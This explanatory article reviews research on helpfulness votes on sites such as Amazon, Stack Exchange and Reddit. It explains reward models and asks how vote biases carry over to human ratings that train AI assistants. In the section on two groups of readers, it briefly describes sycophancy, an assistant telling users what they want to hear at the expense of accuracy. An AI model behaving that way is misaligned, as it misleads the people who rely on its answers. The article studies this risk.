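# Online Helpfulness Votes and What They Imply for Human Ratings of AI Assistants

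## What is a helpfulness vote, and how do human ratings train an assistant?

A helpfulness vote is a reader's response, usually one click, when a website asks whether a review or an answer was helpful. Shopping, travel and question-answering sites use these votes to decide which texts to show first, and researchers have spent two decades testing what the votes measure. Companies that build AI assistants, such as ChatGPT or Claude, collect similar judgments by asking people which of an assistant's answers is better, then use those judgments in training. Both the sites and the companies assume that a reader's quick judgment is a fair guide to how useful a text is.

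### The ratio, the score and the ranking

For years Amazon asked its customers "Was this review helpful to you?" and printed the result in a line such as "26 of 32 people found the following review helpful". *How Opinions are Received by Online Communities* (Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Kossinets and colleagues, 2009) defined the helpfulness ratio as the share of a review's votes that are positive, here 26/32, or 81%. The paper, which used more than four million book reviews, stressed that a helpfulness vote involves three parties, since it records what somebody else thought of a reviewer's opinion of a book. A star rating records only the reviewer's opinion. In the narrow sense, a review is helpful if it helps the reader decide whether to buy, but in practice it counts as helpful if people click the button, for whatever reason.

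The ratio is unstable when a review has few votes. A review whose only voter liked it scores 100%, ahead of one that 97 of 102 people found helpful. In their survey *Modeling and Prediction of Online Product Review Helpfulness*, Ocampo Diaz and Ng (2018) found that researchers frequently drop reviews below some minimum number of votes, which can exclude most of the data. *Predicting Helpfulness of Online Reviews* (2020) found that about half of the reviews in a public collection of Amazon reviews from 2014 had no votes, and another 39% had between one and five. Findings about the ratio are therefore largely based on the minority of reviews that had already received many votes.

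Stack Exchange is a network of question-and-answer communities that grew out of the programmers' site Stack Overflow. Readers can vote an answer up or down, and its score is upvotes minus downvotes. *The myopia of crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2017) reports that from 2009 to 2014, the answer with the highest score appeared at the top of the page, and answers with equal scores appeared in random order. A later staff notice on Meta Stack Exchange, the network's forum about itself, still gives "Highest score" as the default sort order.

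The way a site combines votes affects how it ranks answers. Stack Exchange subtracts downvotes from upvotes, so an answer with nine upvotes and two downvotes ties with one that has seven upvotes and no downvotes. Codidact, a smaller site of the same kind, ranks the second answer higher. Codidact's *Answer scoring and ordering* gives the formula (u + z²/2)/(u + d + z²), where u and d are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes and z is a constant. If z were zero, the score would be the fraction of votes that are upvotes. A larger z pulls the scores of answers with few votes towards one half, so a single upvote no longer gives an answer a perfect score.

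Whichever number a site computes from votes, it helps set the order of texts on the page. The order affects exposure, meaning whether and how often readers see a text, and exposure limits how many people can vote on it. In 2015 Amazon began to rank reviews with a machine-learned model that gives more weight to newer and more helpful ones, according to GeekWire's *Amazon changes its influential formula for calculating product ratings*. Votes are only one of several factors in the order, but they are valuable to sellers. The British consumer organisation Which? found websites that sold helpful votes to Amazon sellers, who could use them to lift chosen reviews and push recent complaints down the page (*How to use Amazon reviews*, 2021).

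### The buttons in 2026

Amazon appears to have removed its negative vote. A May 2026 version of Amazon's *Community Guidelines* allows customers who have spent $50 on the site in the past twelve months to submit helpful votes. It also describes a Report button for reviews that break the rules, but it mentions no negative vote, so shoppers apparently can't vote against a review they find honest but useless. The change seems to be several years old. When Amazon closed comments on reviews in December 2020, the trade news site ChannelX (2020) suggested that readers use the helpful button to show appreciation and did not mention a button for unhelpful reviews.

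Calculating a helpfulness ratio requires both helpful and unhelpful votes. *Social influence makes outlier opinions in online reviews offer more helpful information* instead uses the number of helpful votes on Amazon reviews, and treats a review with a very large number as more helpful. But a review may have few votes either because readers disliked it or because they never saw it. Amazon still advises shoppers to sort by "Top reviews" for what others found most helpful, or by "Most recent". It also offers a short AI-written summary of the reviews, which gives hurried shoppers less reason to read individual reviews and vote on them.

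Stack Overflow has kept both upvotes and downvotes and let more people cast them. Members used to need 15 reputation points to upvote and 125 to downvote, and they earn those points largely through other people's votes. In November 2025, Stack Overflow (2025) announced "free votes" for users below those thresholds. The site then began a redesign, with a public beta on February 24, 2026 and a full launch planned for April. In its preview, Stack Overflow (2026) listed a new layout, simpler navigation and room for open-ended questions, and did not announce an end to downvoting. However, members now post far fewer questions to vote on, so research on the site's votes is mostly about its past. Huxiu's *Stack Overflow月度新提问量降至1304个，AI工具与社区文化导致衰退* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology press, reported 1,304 new questions in July 2026, compared with about 207,000 in March 2014.

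A site without a negative button may lose less than one would expect, because readers rarely press one. Stack Overflow's *The value of downvoting, or how Hacker News gets it wrong* (2009) reported 1,251,020 upvotes and 122,141 downvotes in the site's first months, about ten to one. The site deliberately discouraged downvotes by taking a little reputation from the voter for each one. The imbalance was far greater on a large Asian restaurant site that offered "helpful" and "not helpful" side by side. *Review Helpfulness Scores vs. Review Unhelpfulness Scores* (Yu, Gutt and Khern-am-nuai, 2024) analysed 157,285 of the site's reviews from 2016, which received an average of 5.98 helpful votes and 0.02 unhelpful ones in their first 30 days.

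A review's length, photos and readability helped predict its helpful votes, but none of them reliably predicted its unhelpful votes. Members who had received a larger share of unhelpful votes in one month cast more of them in the next. A "not helpful" click on that site may therefore reflect the voter more than the review.

### Seeing, choosing to vote, judging

Behind every vote lie three steps. A reader has to see the text, choose to vote, and judge the text helpful or unhelpful. (In the reader's mind the judgment may well come before the choice to click.) As a piece of bookkeeping:

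positive votes = readers × share of readers who vote × share of voters who approve

A plain count of helpful votes grows with all three factors. The ratio's main advantage is that it removes the effect of the number of readers, but it still depends on which readers vote. Suppose 1,000 people read a review, and 500 find it helpful and 500 do not. If 5.2% of the satisfied readers vote and only 1.2% of the dissatisfied ones do, the site records 26 positive votes and 6 negative ones. The statement "26 of 32 people found this helpful" is then true of the voters, but only half of all the readers found the review helpful.

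A lack of votes is just as hard to interpret. Nayeem and Rafiei (2023), in *On the Role of Reviewer Expertise in Temporal Review Helpfulness Prediction*, collected 225,664 reviews from TripAdvisor, and close to a third had no helpful votes. They note that only a tiny proportion of customers vote, and that votes are scarcest for recent reviews and unpopular products. *Negative Confidence-Aware Weakly Supervised Binary Classification for Effective Review Helpfulness Classification* (2020) points out that a new review without votes may be good, because the site may have shown it to very few people. Older reviews have at least had time to collect votes.

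Researchers can separate how often people read a review from how often those readers vote only if a site shares its reading records, and few studies have them. The restaurant site shared its log, and Yu and colleagues found that reviews with more reads collected more votes of both kinds. But the log shows an average of only 6.34 reads per review in the first 30 days, barely more than the number of helpful votes. Either the site's members vote far more readily than shoppers elsewhere, or the log misses many reads.

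Most of the distortions researchers have found in votes affect one step more than the others. A high place on the page and an early posting date bring a text more readers. A visible tally of earlier votes can change both whether people vote and how they judge the text. Length, a confident tone and agreement with the reader's opinion mainly affect the judgment. This distinction matters for AI assistants because the procedures for collecting their ratings greatly change what people read and whether they vote, but have rather little effect on how they judge it.

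### From human judgments to a trained assistant

An AI assistant begins as a language model, a program trained to predict the next word in a large body of text. This training makes it fluent, but a fluent continuation of a question may not be a good answer. Developers therefore train the model further on human judgments of its answers.

Human ratings are usually recorded as preference pairs, each made up of two texts and a label marking the one somebody judged better. In the standard procedure, the model produces two answers to the same request, and a person reads both and picks one. Developers often prefer comparisons to scores out of ten because two people may use the scale differently and still agree on which answer is better.

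People cannot judge every answer that a model produces in training, because there are far too many. Developers instead train a second model, the reward model, to predict the score that a person would give. It takes in a request and an answer and returns a single number, r. To connect these numbers with people's choices, developers use a formula named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who published it in 1952:

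P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If answer A has a reward of 2 and answer B a reward of 1, the difference is 1. The formula gives 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or about 0.73, which means that roughly 73 in 100 people should prefer A. Only the difference counts, so rewards of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction. The reward has no natural zero and does not measure usefulness in any unit. The formula can also be used to estimate the difference in reward from people's choices. If 26 of 32 people prefer A to B, the difference that fits their choices is the natural logarithm of 26/6, or about 1.47.

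Training adjusts the reward model until the formula gives high probability to the choices people made. In the example, the model gave A a 73% chance of being picked, so it needs only a small correction if the person picked A and a larger one if the person picked B. Over many thousands of pairs, the reward comes to reflect the features that best predict which answer people choose. Accuracy raises the reward to the extent that people notice and prefer it, and the same is true of any other feature, good or bad.

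Burghardt and colleagues fitted the same S-shaped curve to votes on Stack Exchange. Where a reward model uses a difference in reward, their formula uses the "utility" of choosing an answer, which they calculated from attributes such as the answer's place in the list and the space it takes up on the screen. It would be strange to read that utility as a measure of quality, because we can see which attributes went into it. A reward model is the same kind of fit, but it learns which attributes to use, and nobody has a complete list of them.

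The assistant then writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. A training algorithm changes the assistant's internal settings so that high-scoring answers become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Engineers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback. They usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, because the reward model is most reliable on texts like the ones people rated. Some newer methods have no separate reward model and instead apply the Bradley-Terry formula to the probabilities the assistant gives to the two answers. Developers now also reward code that passes its tests and use AI judges that work from written rules. Human preference matters most for requests that have no checkable answer, which include much of what people ask an assistant.

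The human judgments come from four main sources. Developers pay people to compare answers, usually under written instructions. They collect the thumbs up or thumbs down that users can click under an assistant's answers. They can also draw on public comparison sites such as Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023, where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better reply. Finally, they use votes from online communities such as Stack Exchange and Reddit, pairing a higher-scored answer with a lower-scored one to the same question.

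When community votes are used to train an assistant, the helpfulness votes themselves are the training data, so their faults can carry over. It is less clear whether the other three sources share those faults. A paid rater compares assigned pairs instead of reading a ranked page and normally sees no tally of earlier votes, but is still a reader with limited time who has to decide which text seems more helpful. Which faults of helpfulness votes should we then expect in the ratings that train AI assistants, and which are limited to the websites where researchers found them?

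## Do helpfulness votes measure usefulness, or agreement with the reader?

Whether the faults of helpfulness votes carry over to ratings of AI assistants depends on what the votes measure. Researchers have compared votes with fresh judgments of the same reviews, with the star ratings other reviewers gave, with the choices of people who could not see any votes, and with sales. Most of these comparisons suggest that votes are related to the quality of a text, though often loosely. Readers also vote for reviews that match what they already think, and on products that divide opinion this bias can determine which reviews rank highest.

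### Grading the reviews again

For *Low-Quality Product Review Detection in Opinion Summarization*, Liu, Cao and colleagues (2007) collected 23,141 Amazon reviews of 946 digital cameras. Half of the reviews had more than 90% positive votes, and 9,100 had only positive votes, which makes it hard to tell a good review from a mediocre one. The team also suspected that rank and posting date affected the votes, so they wrote their own standard of quality and hired people to apply it.

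The standard has four grades. A "best" review covers several aspects of the camera in detail and with convincing evidence, so that a shopper could rely on it alone. A "good" review is fairly complete but gives less evidence, and a "fair" one is brief and covers only some aspects. A "bad" review is misleading or mostly about something other than the camera, and shoppers can ignore it.

Two people independently graded 4,909 reviews of 100 randomly chosen cameras. They agreed on the grade for about 87% of the reviews. Their kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement. Each gave about 40% of the reviews the lowest grade.

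Liu and colleagues then took pairs of reviews with different grades and checked whether the helpfulness ratio put them in the same order. It failed to for about 45% of the pairs. A coin toss would get 50% wrong, so the votes were barely better than chance at predicting the grades. Some of the disagreement may be noise, since ratios based on only a few votes are unreliable and the researchers do not mention a minimum number of votes. Ties must have been common too, and it is unclear whether they counted as errors.

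To find out which order was more reasonable, the team drew 100 pairs of reviews that one of the graders had ordered differently from the votes. A third person, who knew neither the written standard nor the existing orders, picked the better review in each pair and agreed with the grader 85 times. A fourth person also agreed with the grader 85 times, though not on exactly the same pairs.

The 15% figure covers only pairs on which the votes and the grader disagreed, so it doesn't show how often the votes are right overall. In a random sample of 100 pairs, the votes and the grader would agree on about 55 and disagree on about 45. If the judge sided with the votes on 15% of the disputed pairs, that would be about 7 pairs. If the judge also accepted the shared order on all of the other 55, the votes would match the judge on 62 pairs and the grader would match on 93. Both figures would be lower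 if the judge rejected some of the shared orders. The votes therefore look like a weak guide to what an attentive reader prefers, but a much better one than 15% suggests.

The test cannot show which reviews would have helped more people choose a camera. The judges were reading reviews as a task, with no purchase in mind, and such readers may prefer more thorough text. Their choices support the written standard as a description of a good review, but a particular shopper may need a different one.

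Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues make a similar point in their reply. Amazon never defined "helpful", so voters may have had a different and reasonable standard in mind. In one review that the camera study printed as an example of "fair", the reviewer complains about a delay of some five seconds between photos but otherwise finds the camera competent for its price. Five of the six people who voted on the review found it helpful, which seems sensible, since many buyers would want to know about the delay. Readers may also value a review for what it adds to the others on the page. A single line that points out a serious flaw in another review could be very helpful and would still get a low grade for completeness. Even the two graders, who used the same written standard, disagreed on one review in eight.

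Another example from the camera study supports this reply, although Liu and colleagues chose it to show that voters were too generous. All 40 voters approved of a review of the Canon PowerShot S500 that describes the camera's features only briefly. Most of the review explains how a bump on the side fixed an error that had stopped the camera from working, which the owner had seen many others report online. Anyone whose camera had the same error would have found this more useful than a careful account of picture quality, and a shopper would have learned about a common fault.

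Votes did somewhat better on a simpler question. In *Estimating the Helpfulness and Economic Impact of Product Reviews*, Ghose and Ipeirotis had two coders read a sample of 1,000 Amazon reviews of audio and video players, digital cameras and DVDs, and decide whether each was informative. The coders, who could see the star rating but not the votes, agreed with a kappa of 0.74. The researchers then chose 60% as the helpfulness ratio that best separated the informative reviews from the rest. A threshold above a bare majority makes sense on a site where voters are generous. The two experiments do not really conflict, because sorting reviews into two classes is much easier than ranking all the reviews of one camera.

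### Reviews close to the average rating

Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues did without graders. They took the 1,008,466 book reviews in their collection that had at least ten votes each, and examined how the helpfulness ratio depended on the number of stars the reviewer had given the book. They considered four hypotheses:

- Conformity: readers favour reviews whose star rating is close to the book's average.
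- Individual bias: each reader favours reviews that are close to his or her own opinion of the book.
- "Brilliant but cruel": readers take harsh reviewers to be more intelligent and more expert, as the psychologist Teresa Amabile reported in 1983.
- Quality only: readers judge the text alone, and star ratings are linked to votes only because reviewers who give certain ratings also write better reviews.

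The typical helpfulness ratio fell steadily as a review's rating moved away from the book's average, and even small differences had a visible effect. This fits the conformity hypothesis. However, among reviews equally far from the average, those above it generally had higher helpfulness ratios than those below it. The conformity hypothesis predicts no difference between the two, and the brilliant-but-cruel hypothesis predicts the opposite, that the harsher reviews will have higher ratios.

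The researchers then grouped the books by the variance of their star ratings, which measures how far reviewers disagreed. (A book that received only one-star and five-star ratings, in equal numbers, would have a variance of 4.) When reviewers largely agreed about a book, the reviews with the average rating had the highest helpfulness ratios. When they disagreed moderately, reviews slightly above the average had the highest ratios. For the most divisive books, with a variance of about 3 or more, the ratios dipped at the average and peaked on either side of it, with the higher peak on the positive side.

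The same patterns appeared on Amazon's British, German and Japanese sites, which together supplied more than half a million further reviews. The one clear exception was Japan, where the hump below the average was higher than the one above it for divisive products.

### The same text on different books

Star ratings might still reflect the quality of the review, because people who love or hate a divisive book may write livelier and more detailed reviews than people who find it so-so. One way to check is to have a program judge the text. Ghose and Ipeirotis trained a program to predict from a review's style and its author's record whether voters would find it helpful, and it made more mistakes on products with widely varying ratings. They concluded that people voting on such products were often approving or disapproving of the star rating, so a detailed and helpful review could get a bad score.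 Responding to an earlier version of this work, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues objected that the voters may have been right and the program wrong, since it relied on fairly shallow features of the text.

The researchers' own solution was to find the same text attached to different ratings. Amazon customers often reposted reviews, their own or other people's, and the researchers found 8,313 pairs posted to different books in which at least 70% of the sentences were near-duplicates. In one pair, a reviewer warns that a course teaching Chinese through songs will give anybody who tries it a migraine. The other copy was posted to the Korean course in the same series, with the name of the language changed. Of the people who voted, 26 out of 30 found the Chinese version helpful, compared with 7 out of 11 for the Korean one.

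One pair with so few votes proves little, and the average difference in helpfulness ratio over all the pairs was close to zero. Many copies appeared in nearly identical circumstances, so there was no reason for their votes to differ. The researchers therefore sorted the pairs by how far each copy's rating was from the average for its own book. In most of these comparisons the difference was statistically significant, and in every such case the copy closer to the average had the higher helpfulness ratio. When the two copies were equally far from the average but on opposite sides of it, the copy above the average had the higher ratio wherever the difference was significant.

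These results rule out the hypothesis that readers judge only the quality of the text, but they do not quite rule out that readers judge usefulness, which also depends on the product. A review copied from one book to another may describe the second book inaccurately, and a rating far from everyone else's is a sign that it does. Readers who marked that copy down may have been reacting to the inaccuracy.

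Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues consider a related explanation, that voters reward reviews that rate a book close to its real quality, which the average rating happens to track. They reject it as inconsistent with their findings. The two humps do count against it, since such voters should also have favoured reviews near the average for divisive books. But there were too few copied reviews to repeat the variance analysis on them, so the evidence for the two humps does not control for differences in the reviews' text.

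### A model with two groups of readers

The researchers found that individual bias could explain all of these patterns. In their model, every reader has an opinion of the book, measured in stars, and approves of any review whose rating is close enough to that opinion. Readers come from two groups, one that likes the book and one that does not.

Suppose that 60 out of 100 readers think a book deserves five stars and 40 think it deserves one, and that each approves of reviews within one star of their own view. The average opinion is (60 × 5 + 40 × 1)/100 = 3.4 stars. A three-star review is the closest to this average, but nobody approves of it because it is two stars away from every reader's view. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a book that 60 readers rate four stars and 40 rate three, for an average of 3.6.

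| Stars given by the reviewer | Approval when 60 readers say five stars and 40 say one | Approval when 60 readers say four stars and 40 say three |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 0% |
| 2 | 40% | 40% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% |
| 4 | 60% | 100% |
| 5 | 60% | 60% |

The readers in both examples ignore the average. Yet the votes on the less divisive book look like conformity, with approval highest near the average and lower on both sides. The five-star review also gets more approval than the two-star review, although both are about a star and a half from the average, because more readers lean towards the favourable side. The model can therefore explain why positive reviews do better without assuming that readers prefer praise for its own sake.

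In general terms, let p be the share of readers in the favourable group and q = 1 − p the share in the other. Let μ be the average opinion of all readers and α the distance between the averages of the two groups. The favourable group then has an average of μ + qα, and the other has an average of μ − pα. In the divisive example, p is 0.6, α is 4 and μ is 3.4, which gives 5 and 1. If f(x) and g(x) describe how opinions are spread within the two groups, and readers approve only of reviews very close to their own opinion, then approval of a review with rating x is roughly proportional to

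h(x) = p·f(x) + q·g(x)

The researchers proved that h has a single peak when α is small enough, and a dip between the two groups when α is large enough. The proof assumes only that each group's opinions spread smoothly and symmetrically around a single peak. The single peak in h lies slightly above the overall average, as it did on Amazon, if the two groups also have the same spread of opinion, the favourable group is larger, and a further technical condition holds. The Japanese exception would follow if the unfavourable group were larger.

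The authors claim only that at least one simple model fits their data. They did not know what any voter thought of a book, or when anyone voted, so they could not tell what the book's average rating was at the time of each vote. The model also assumes, strangely, that voters already have an opinion of a book they are deciding whether to buy. Many of them may have already read it, in which case their votes measure whether one reader agrees with another rather than whether the review helps a shopper.

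Agreement may itself be useful when the question is one of taste. A fan of horror novels can learn more from a reviewer who shares that taste than from one who dislikes the genre, and can honestly vote the fellow fan's review helpful. But a site adds up the votes and shows everyone the same result, so if 60% of readers share one taste, their favourite reviews outrank those of the other 40%, even for readers in that 40%. Agreement is not useful in the same way on questions of fact, where the most useful answer may be the one that corrects the reader. If people rate an assistant's answers by how well they match their own beliefs, training on those ratings would encourage sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy.

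### Opinions formed from the average rating

Most sites show the average rating first, so shoppers can have an opinion of a product before they read any reviews, even if they have never used it. Yin, Mitra and Zhang (2016), in *When Do Consumers Value Positive vs. Negative Reviews?*, proposed that shoppers form a first impression from the average and then prefer reviews that confirm it, which they call confirmation bias. The opposite is also plausible, since a review that contradicts the average contains more new information. To test which is true, they followed 505 popular apps in Apple's App Store for 62 days in the summer of 2013, and each day recorded the votes on each review and each app's average rating.

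During those two months, users cast 8,006 votes on the reviews. About 76% were helpful, or roughly 3.2 helpful votes for every unhelpful one. Each star of distance between a review's rating and the app's average cut the odds of a helpful vote by 38%. A cut of that size would lower the ratio to about 2 to 1, or 66% helpful. For 95,926 older reviews that received no new votes in that period, the cut was 24%. Both estimates account for the review's length, age and reading difficulty, among other things.

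The effect was weaker for apps whose ratings varied widely and when the store did not display an average, for example because an app had too few ratings. This suggests that the displayed average, and not only their own experience of the app, shapes what readers think. The evidence is not conclusive, because apps with few ratings differ from popular ones in other ways. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data exactly why the bias occurs or whether readers are aware of it.

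They also considered that users choose which reviews to vote on. When they compared reviews that received votes with similar ones on the same page that did not, each star of distance from the average still reduced the odds of a helpful vote by about 28%. Reviews far from the average were, if anything, slightly more likely to receive a vote, so readers apparently noticed the unusual ratings and disapproved of them.

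The result may settle an old disagreement about whether readers find praise or criticism more helpful. For apps averaging four or five stars, positive reviews were more likely to be voted helpful. For apps averaging one or two stars, negative reviews were, and at three stars there was no difference. Most products have high averages, so studies of real sites tend to find that readers rate praise as more helpful. In laboratory experiments, people often see a review without any average, and they tend to rate criticism as more helpful. Yin and colleagues suggest that sites could ask whether a review is "accurate and informative" instead of whether it is helpful, but they did not test the change.

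Readers take cues from the author as well as from the average. Stack Exchange shows the author's reputation score and badges with every answer. Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram (2019), in *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms*, estimated the effect of these cues with instrumental variables, a method that isolates changes in a cue that should affect votes only through the cue itself. They found that badges influenced votes more than the reputation score did, and that ordinary regression had understated the effect of gold badges by a factor of 1.6 to 2.2. Trusting a proven author is a reasonable shortcut for a busy reader, but it makes votes a poorer measure of the answer itself.

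### What "unhelpful" votes measure

If readers vote for reviews they agree with, they should also vote against reviews they disagree with. The Asian restaurant site that Yu and colleagues studied offers some evidence of this. A review's star rating predicted its unhelpful votes, though most of its other features did not. The researchers' estimates imply that reviews with about four stars, close to the site's average of 3.87, received the fewest unhelpful votes. A one-star review could expect about 2.4 times as many unhelpful votes as an otherwise similar four-star review, and a five-star review about 1.1 times as many. We would expect roughly this pattern if people click "not helpful" when they disagree with a verdict. However, Yu and colleagues did not measure how far each review's rating was from its own restaurant's average, which would be a better test.

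Unhelpful votes on the site were not simply the reverse of helpful ones. If they were, longer reviews and reviews with more photos should have received clearly fewer unhelpful votes, but they received slightly more, a difference that may be due to chance. Unhelpful votes were so rare that weak effects would be easy to miss, but the estimates are precise enough to support this conclusion.

A stricter test also found that members who receive unhelpful votes go on to cast more of them. For each month of 2016, the researchers matched members who had received unhelpful votes with similar members who had not. The recipients cast 0.40 more unhelpful votes on average, and the difference was statistically significant in every month. That is a large effect on this site, where even members who both voted and wrote reviews cast only about 0.24 unhelpful votes a month. Receiving helpful votes had no statistically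 significant effect on how many helpful votes members cast in any month.

Yu and colleagues explain this as an attempt to restore one's peace of mind after criticism. It can hardly be revenge on the voter, because the site does not reveal who cast a vote. Another possible explanation is that members who review controversial restaurants both receive and cast more unhelpful votes than others. In either case, a count that subtracts unhelpful votes from helpful ones, or a ratio that combines them, treats two rather different kinds of behaviour as opposites.

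### Scores compared with independent choices

Star ratings are indirect evidence of what voters respond to. A more direct test is to show the same material to new people, without the votes or the ranking, and ask which they prefer. Glenski, Stoddard and colleagues (2018), in *GuessTheKarma*, did this with 400 pairs of images that users had posted to Reddit, a network of forums where members vote posts up or down. In their online game, players saw two images with their titles, chose the one they preferred and guessed which had received more upvotes. The guessing was mainly to make the game fun. In early 2017 the game had 2,660 players, who made 20,674 choices, or about 50 for each pair.

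In 68% of the pairs, most players chose the image with the higher Reddit score, compared with 50% expected by chance. When one image was in the top 5% of its forum and the other in the bottom half, the figure was nearly 90%. Among high-scoring images, differences in score did little to predict which one players chose.

The researchers repeated the comparison using each image's view count on Imgur, the site that hosted many of the images. Most players chose the image with more views in about 65% of the pairs. People can view an image without liking it, yet view counts predicted the players' preferences almost as well as votes did. The two measures are closely linked because a high score on Reddit brings an image more views.

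Disagreement among the players explains part of the gap between Reddit's scores and the players' choices. Players often disagreed, and when 50 people split almost evenly, the majority's choice is close to arbitrary. The scores matched the majority in about 60% of the pairs on which players agreed least and about 75% of those on which they agreed most. Individual players matched the scores even less often, preferring the higher-scoring image only 54% of the time. But their guesses about the scores were right 61% of the time, so they evidently knew some of the ways Reddit users' tastes differed from their own.

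The game measured which pictures people like, not which texts they find useful. Many players came from a forum about web games, and they saw the images months or years after the original voters did. Glenski and colleagues attribute the mismatch mainly to the way Reddit ranks posts and displays scores, but a difference in taste between players and voters could also produce it. The researchers also left out pairs of two low-scoring images, because early testers found them too hard, and included few pairs with very different scores. The exact percentages may therefore not apply elsewhere. The result is still relevant to developers who turn community votes into preference pairs, because a wide gap between two scores probably reflects a real preference, but a narrow one may reflect very little.

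### Votes and purchases

If helpful reviews help people decide what to buy, then votes should have some relation to what people buy. Ghose and Ipeirotis followed 411 popular products on Amazon for 15 months and used each product's sales rank as a stand-in for its sales. They also used software to estimate how subjective each sentence in a review was, to distinguish personal impressions from factual description.

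For audio and video players, reviews that mixed factual sentences with very personal ones had higher helpfulness ratios but were followed by lower sales. Reviews that were more personal throughout had lower helpfulness ratios but were followed by higher sales.

The evidence for this is fairly weak. For digital cameras, neither feature had a statistically significant relation to sales. For DVDs, mixed reviews were associated with lower sales, but their higher helpfulness ratios could have been due to chance. Even for audio and video players, the link between mixed reviews and helpfulness votes was only marginally significant. The researchers also note that reviews may reflect a trend in sales without causing it.

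A larger problem is that sales do not measure usefulness either. A review that warns people about a bad camera is useful and should reduce its sales. Ghose and Ipeirotis also found that negative reviews could be associated with higher sales if they were detailed and easy to read, perhaps because the faults they described did not matter to every buyer. A more direct test of usefulness would be whether buyers who had read the most highly voted reviews were happier with their purchases or returned fewer items.

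## How much of a vote count comes from position and early posting?

Readers can only vote on texts they see, and what they see depends partly on where a site places each text and how long it has been there. In an experiment that separated position from content, the top item in a list got about five times as much attention as one lower down. Posting early also brings more votes. The evidence suggests that position and early posting affect the number of votes a text receives far more than its helpfulness ratio, though they do affect the ratio somewhat.

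### Votes by rank and by date

Liu and colleagues collected camera reviews from Amazon and averaged the raw counts of helpful votes at each rank for the 127 cameras with at least 50 reviews. The top review averaged more than 250 votes and the second more than 140, and the numbers fell steeply from there. Reviews from the first months after a camera's release had the most votes, and later reviews had progressively fewer.

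Liu and colleagues gave two reasons why top-ranked reviews get more votes. More people see them, and a large number of votes gives a review an authority that may sway the next voter. They said older reviews have more votes because they have had longer to collect them.

These averages prove little about the effect of position. Amazon used votes to rank reviews, so the top reviews would have had the most votes even if every shopper had read every review. Good reviews also rise in the ranking. The pattern by date is just as ambiguous. People who buy a camera in its first month may know more about cameras than later buyers and write better reviews. A new camera may also attract more shoppers, and therefore more voters, than one near the end of production. To measure the effect of position, researchers have to put the same text in different places.

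### Appeal and visibility

*Leveraging Position Bias to Improve Peer Recommendation* (Lerman and Hogg, 2014) reports an experiment with 100 science stories. Lerman and Hogg paid people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, 12 cents each to recommend the stories that reported important scientific topics. Participants saw a title and short description of each story on one long page, but not how many recommendations it already had. In one group, 199 people each saw the stories in a different random order.

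The researchers defined a story's appeal as the chance that someone who sees it will vote for it. Its visibility, the chance that someone sees it at all, depends on its place in the list. Their approach implies a simple formula:

expected votes = visitors × visibility of the place × appeal of the text

Appeal combines the readers' decision to vote with their judgment of the text.

Random ordering separates appeal from visibility. Over many visitors, each story appears in each position about equally often, so all stories have the same average visibility. If one story gets twice as many votes as another, it has about twice the appeal. Lerman and Hogg then measured the effect of each position. They added up the appeal of the stories shown there to get the number of votes expected if position made no difference, and compared it with the actual number.

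Measured this way, a story at the top got about five times as much attention as one lower in the list. Votes picked up slightly at the very end of the list, perhaps because some people started from the bottom or wanted to look as if they had read everything. The figures for individual positions are rough, since 1,873 votes over 100 positions average only about 19 each. The setting may also have exaggerated the effect. People paid 12 cents to look through 100 stories have good reason to stop early, although shoppers are often in a hurry too.

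Suppose two reviews are equally good, but 1,000 people read the one at the top of the page and 200 read the other. For each review, 10% of readers vote, and 80% of those voters find it helpful. The top review gets 80 helpful votes and 20 unhelpful ones, and the lower review gets 16 and 4. Judged by helpful votes alone, the top review looks five times as good, even though 8% of each review's readers voted it helpful and both reviews have a helpfulness ratio of 80%.

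To get as many helpful votes as the higher review, the lower one would need five times the appeal, and few texts are that much better than their rivals. In the experiment, the most appealing of the 100 stories had about four times the appeal of the least appealing, so it could get fewer votes in a poor position than the least appealing story would get at the top.

The distortion grows when a site uses votes to set the order. Lerman and Hogg showed other participants the stories ranked by the number of recommendations so far. After about 50 people, the order had almost stopped changing, and the stories near the top kept collecting votes because of their position. Lerman and Hogg ran this version twice from the same starting order. Among the most appealing quarter of the stories, votes in one run had no statistically significant relation to votes in the other. Participants could not see the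 vote counts, so they were not copying earlier voters, and position alone was enough to turn small early differences into large ones.

Ranking by votes still helped. For most participants, stories from the most appealing fifth filled at least 40% of the first 20 places, compared with about 20% in a random order. So the votes were fairly good at placing appealing stories above dull ones, but poor at ordering the appealing ones. Glenski and colleagues found something similar on Reddit, where differences in score between high-scoring images were a poor guide to which one people preferred.

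### How Stack Exchange broke ties

In August 2009, Stack Exchange stopped listing answers with the same score from oldest to newest and began listing them in random order. Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman (2018), in *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems*, treated the change as a natural experiment, an event that alters one factor for reasons unrelated to the research.

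The study concentrated on Stack Overflow, with about 200,000 votes from before the change and 2.8 million from after it. It included only votes for an answer that was tied with no more than one other. Tied answers show the same score, so the score cannot explain why a voter picks one over the other. The study excluded votes cast after the asker had accepted an answer, because acceptance can move an answer up the page.

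When two answers were tied, the older one was up to 30% more likely to get the vote if the site always listed it first than if the order was random. The effect grew with the number of answers on the page. On pages with 15 answers, about 45% of voters chose the older of the two tied answers when it came first, compared with about 35% under random ordering. Random ordering puts the older answer first half the time, so the 35% is an average over both positions, and the researchers infer that the share is around 25% when the older answer comes second. If so, moving up one place nearly doubles an answer's chance of getting the vote.

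When answers were shown in random order, voters tended to prefer newer answers if there were many on the page and older ones if there were only two or three. One possible reason for preferring a newer answer is that it has had less time to collect votes, so if it has already caught up with an older one, it may well be better.

Oktay, Taylor and Jensen (2010) studied the same change earlier and found no significant effect of position. According to Burghardt and colleagues, that study had apparently pooled all the data. Most questions have only a few answers, and position has little effect on these, so a pooled average can easily hide a large effect on pages with many answers. The null result is therefore compatible with the later finding.

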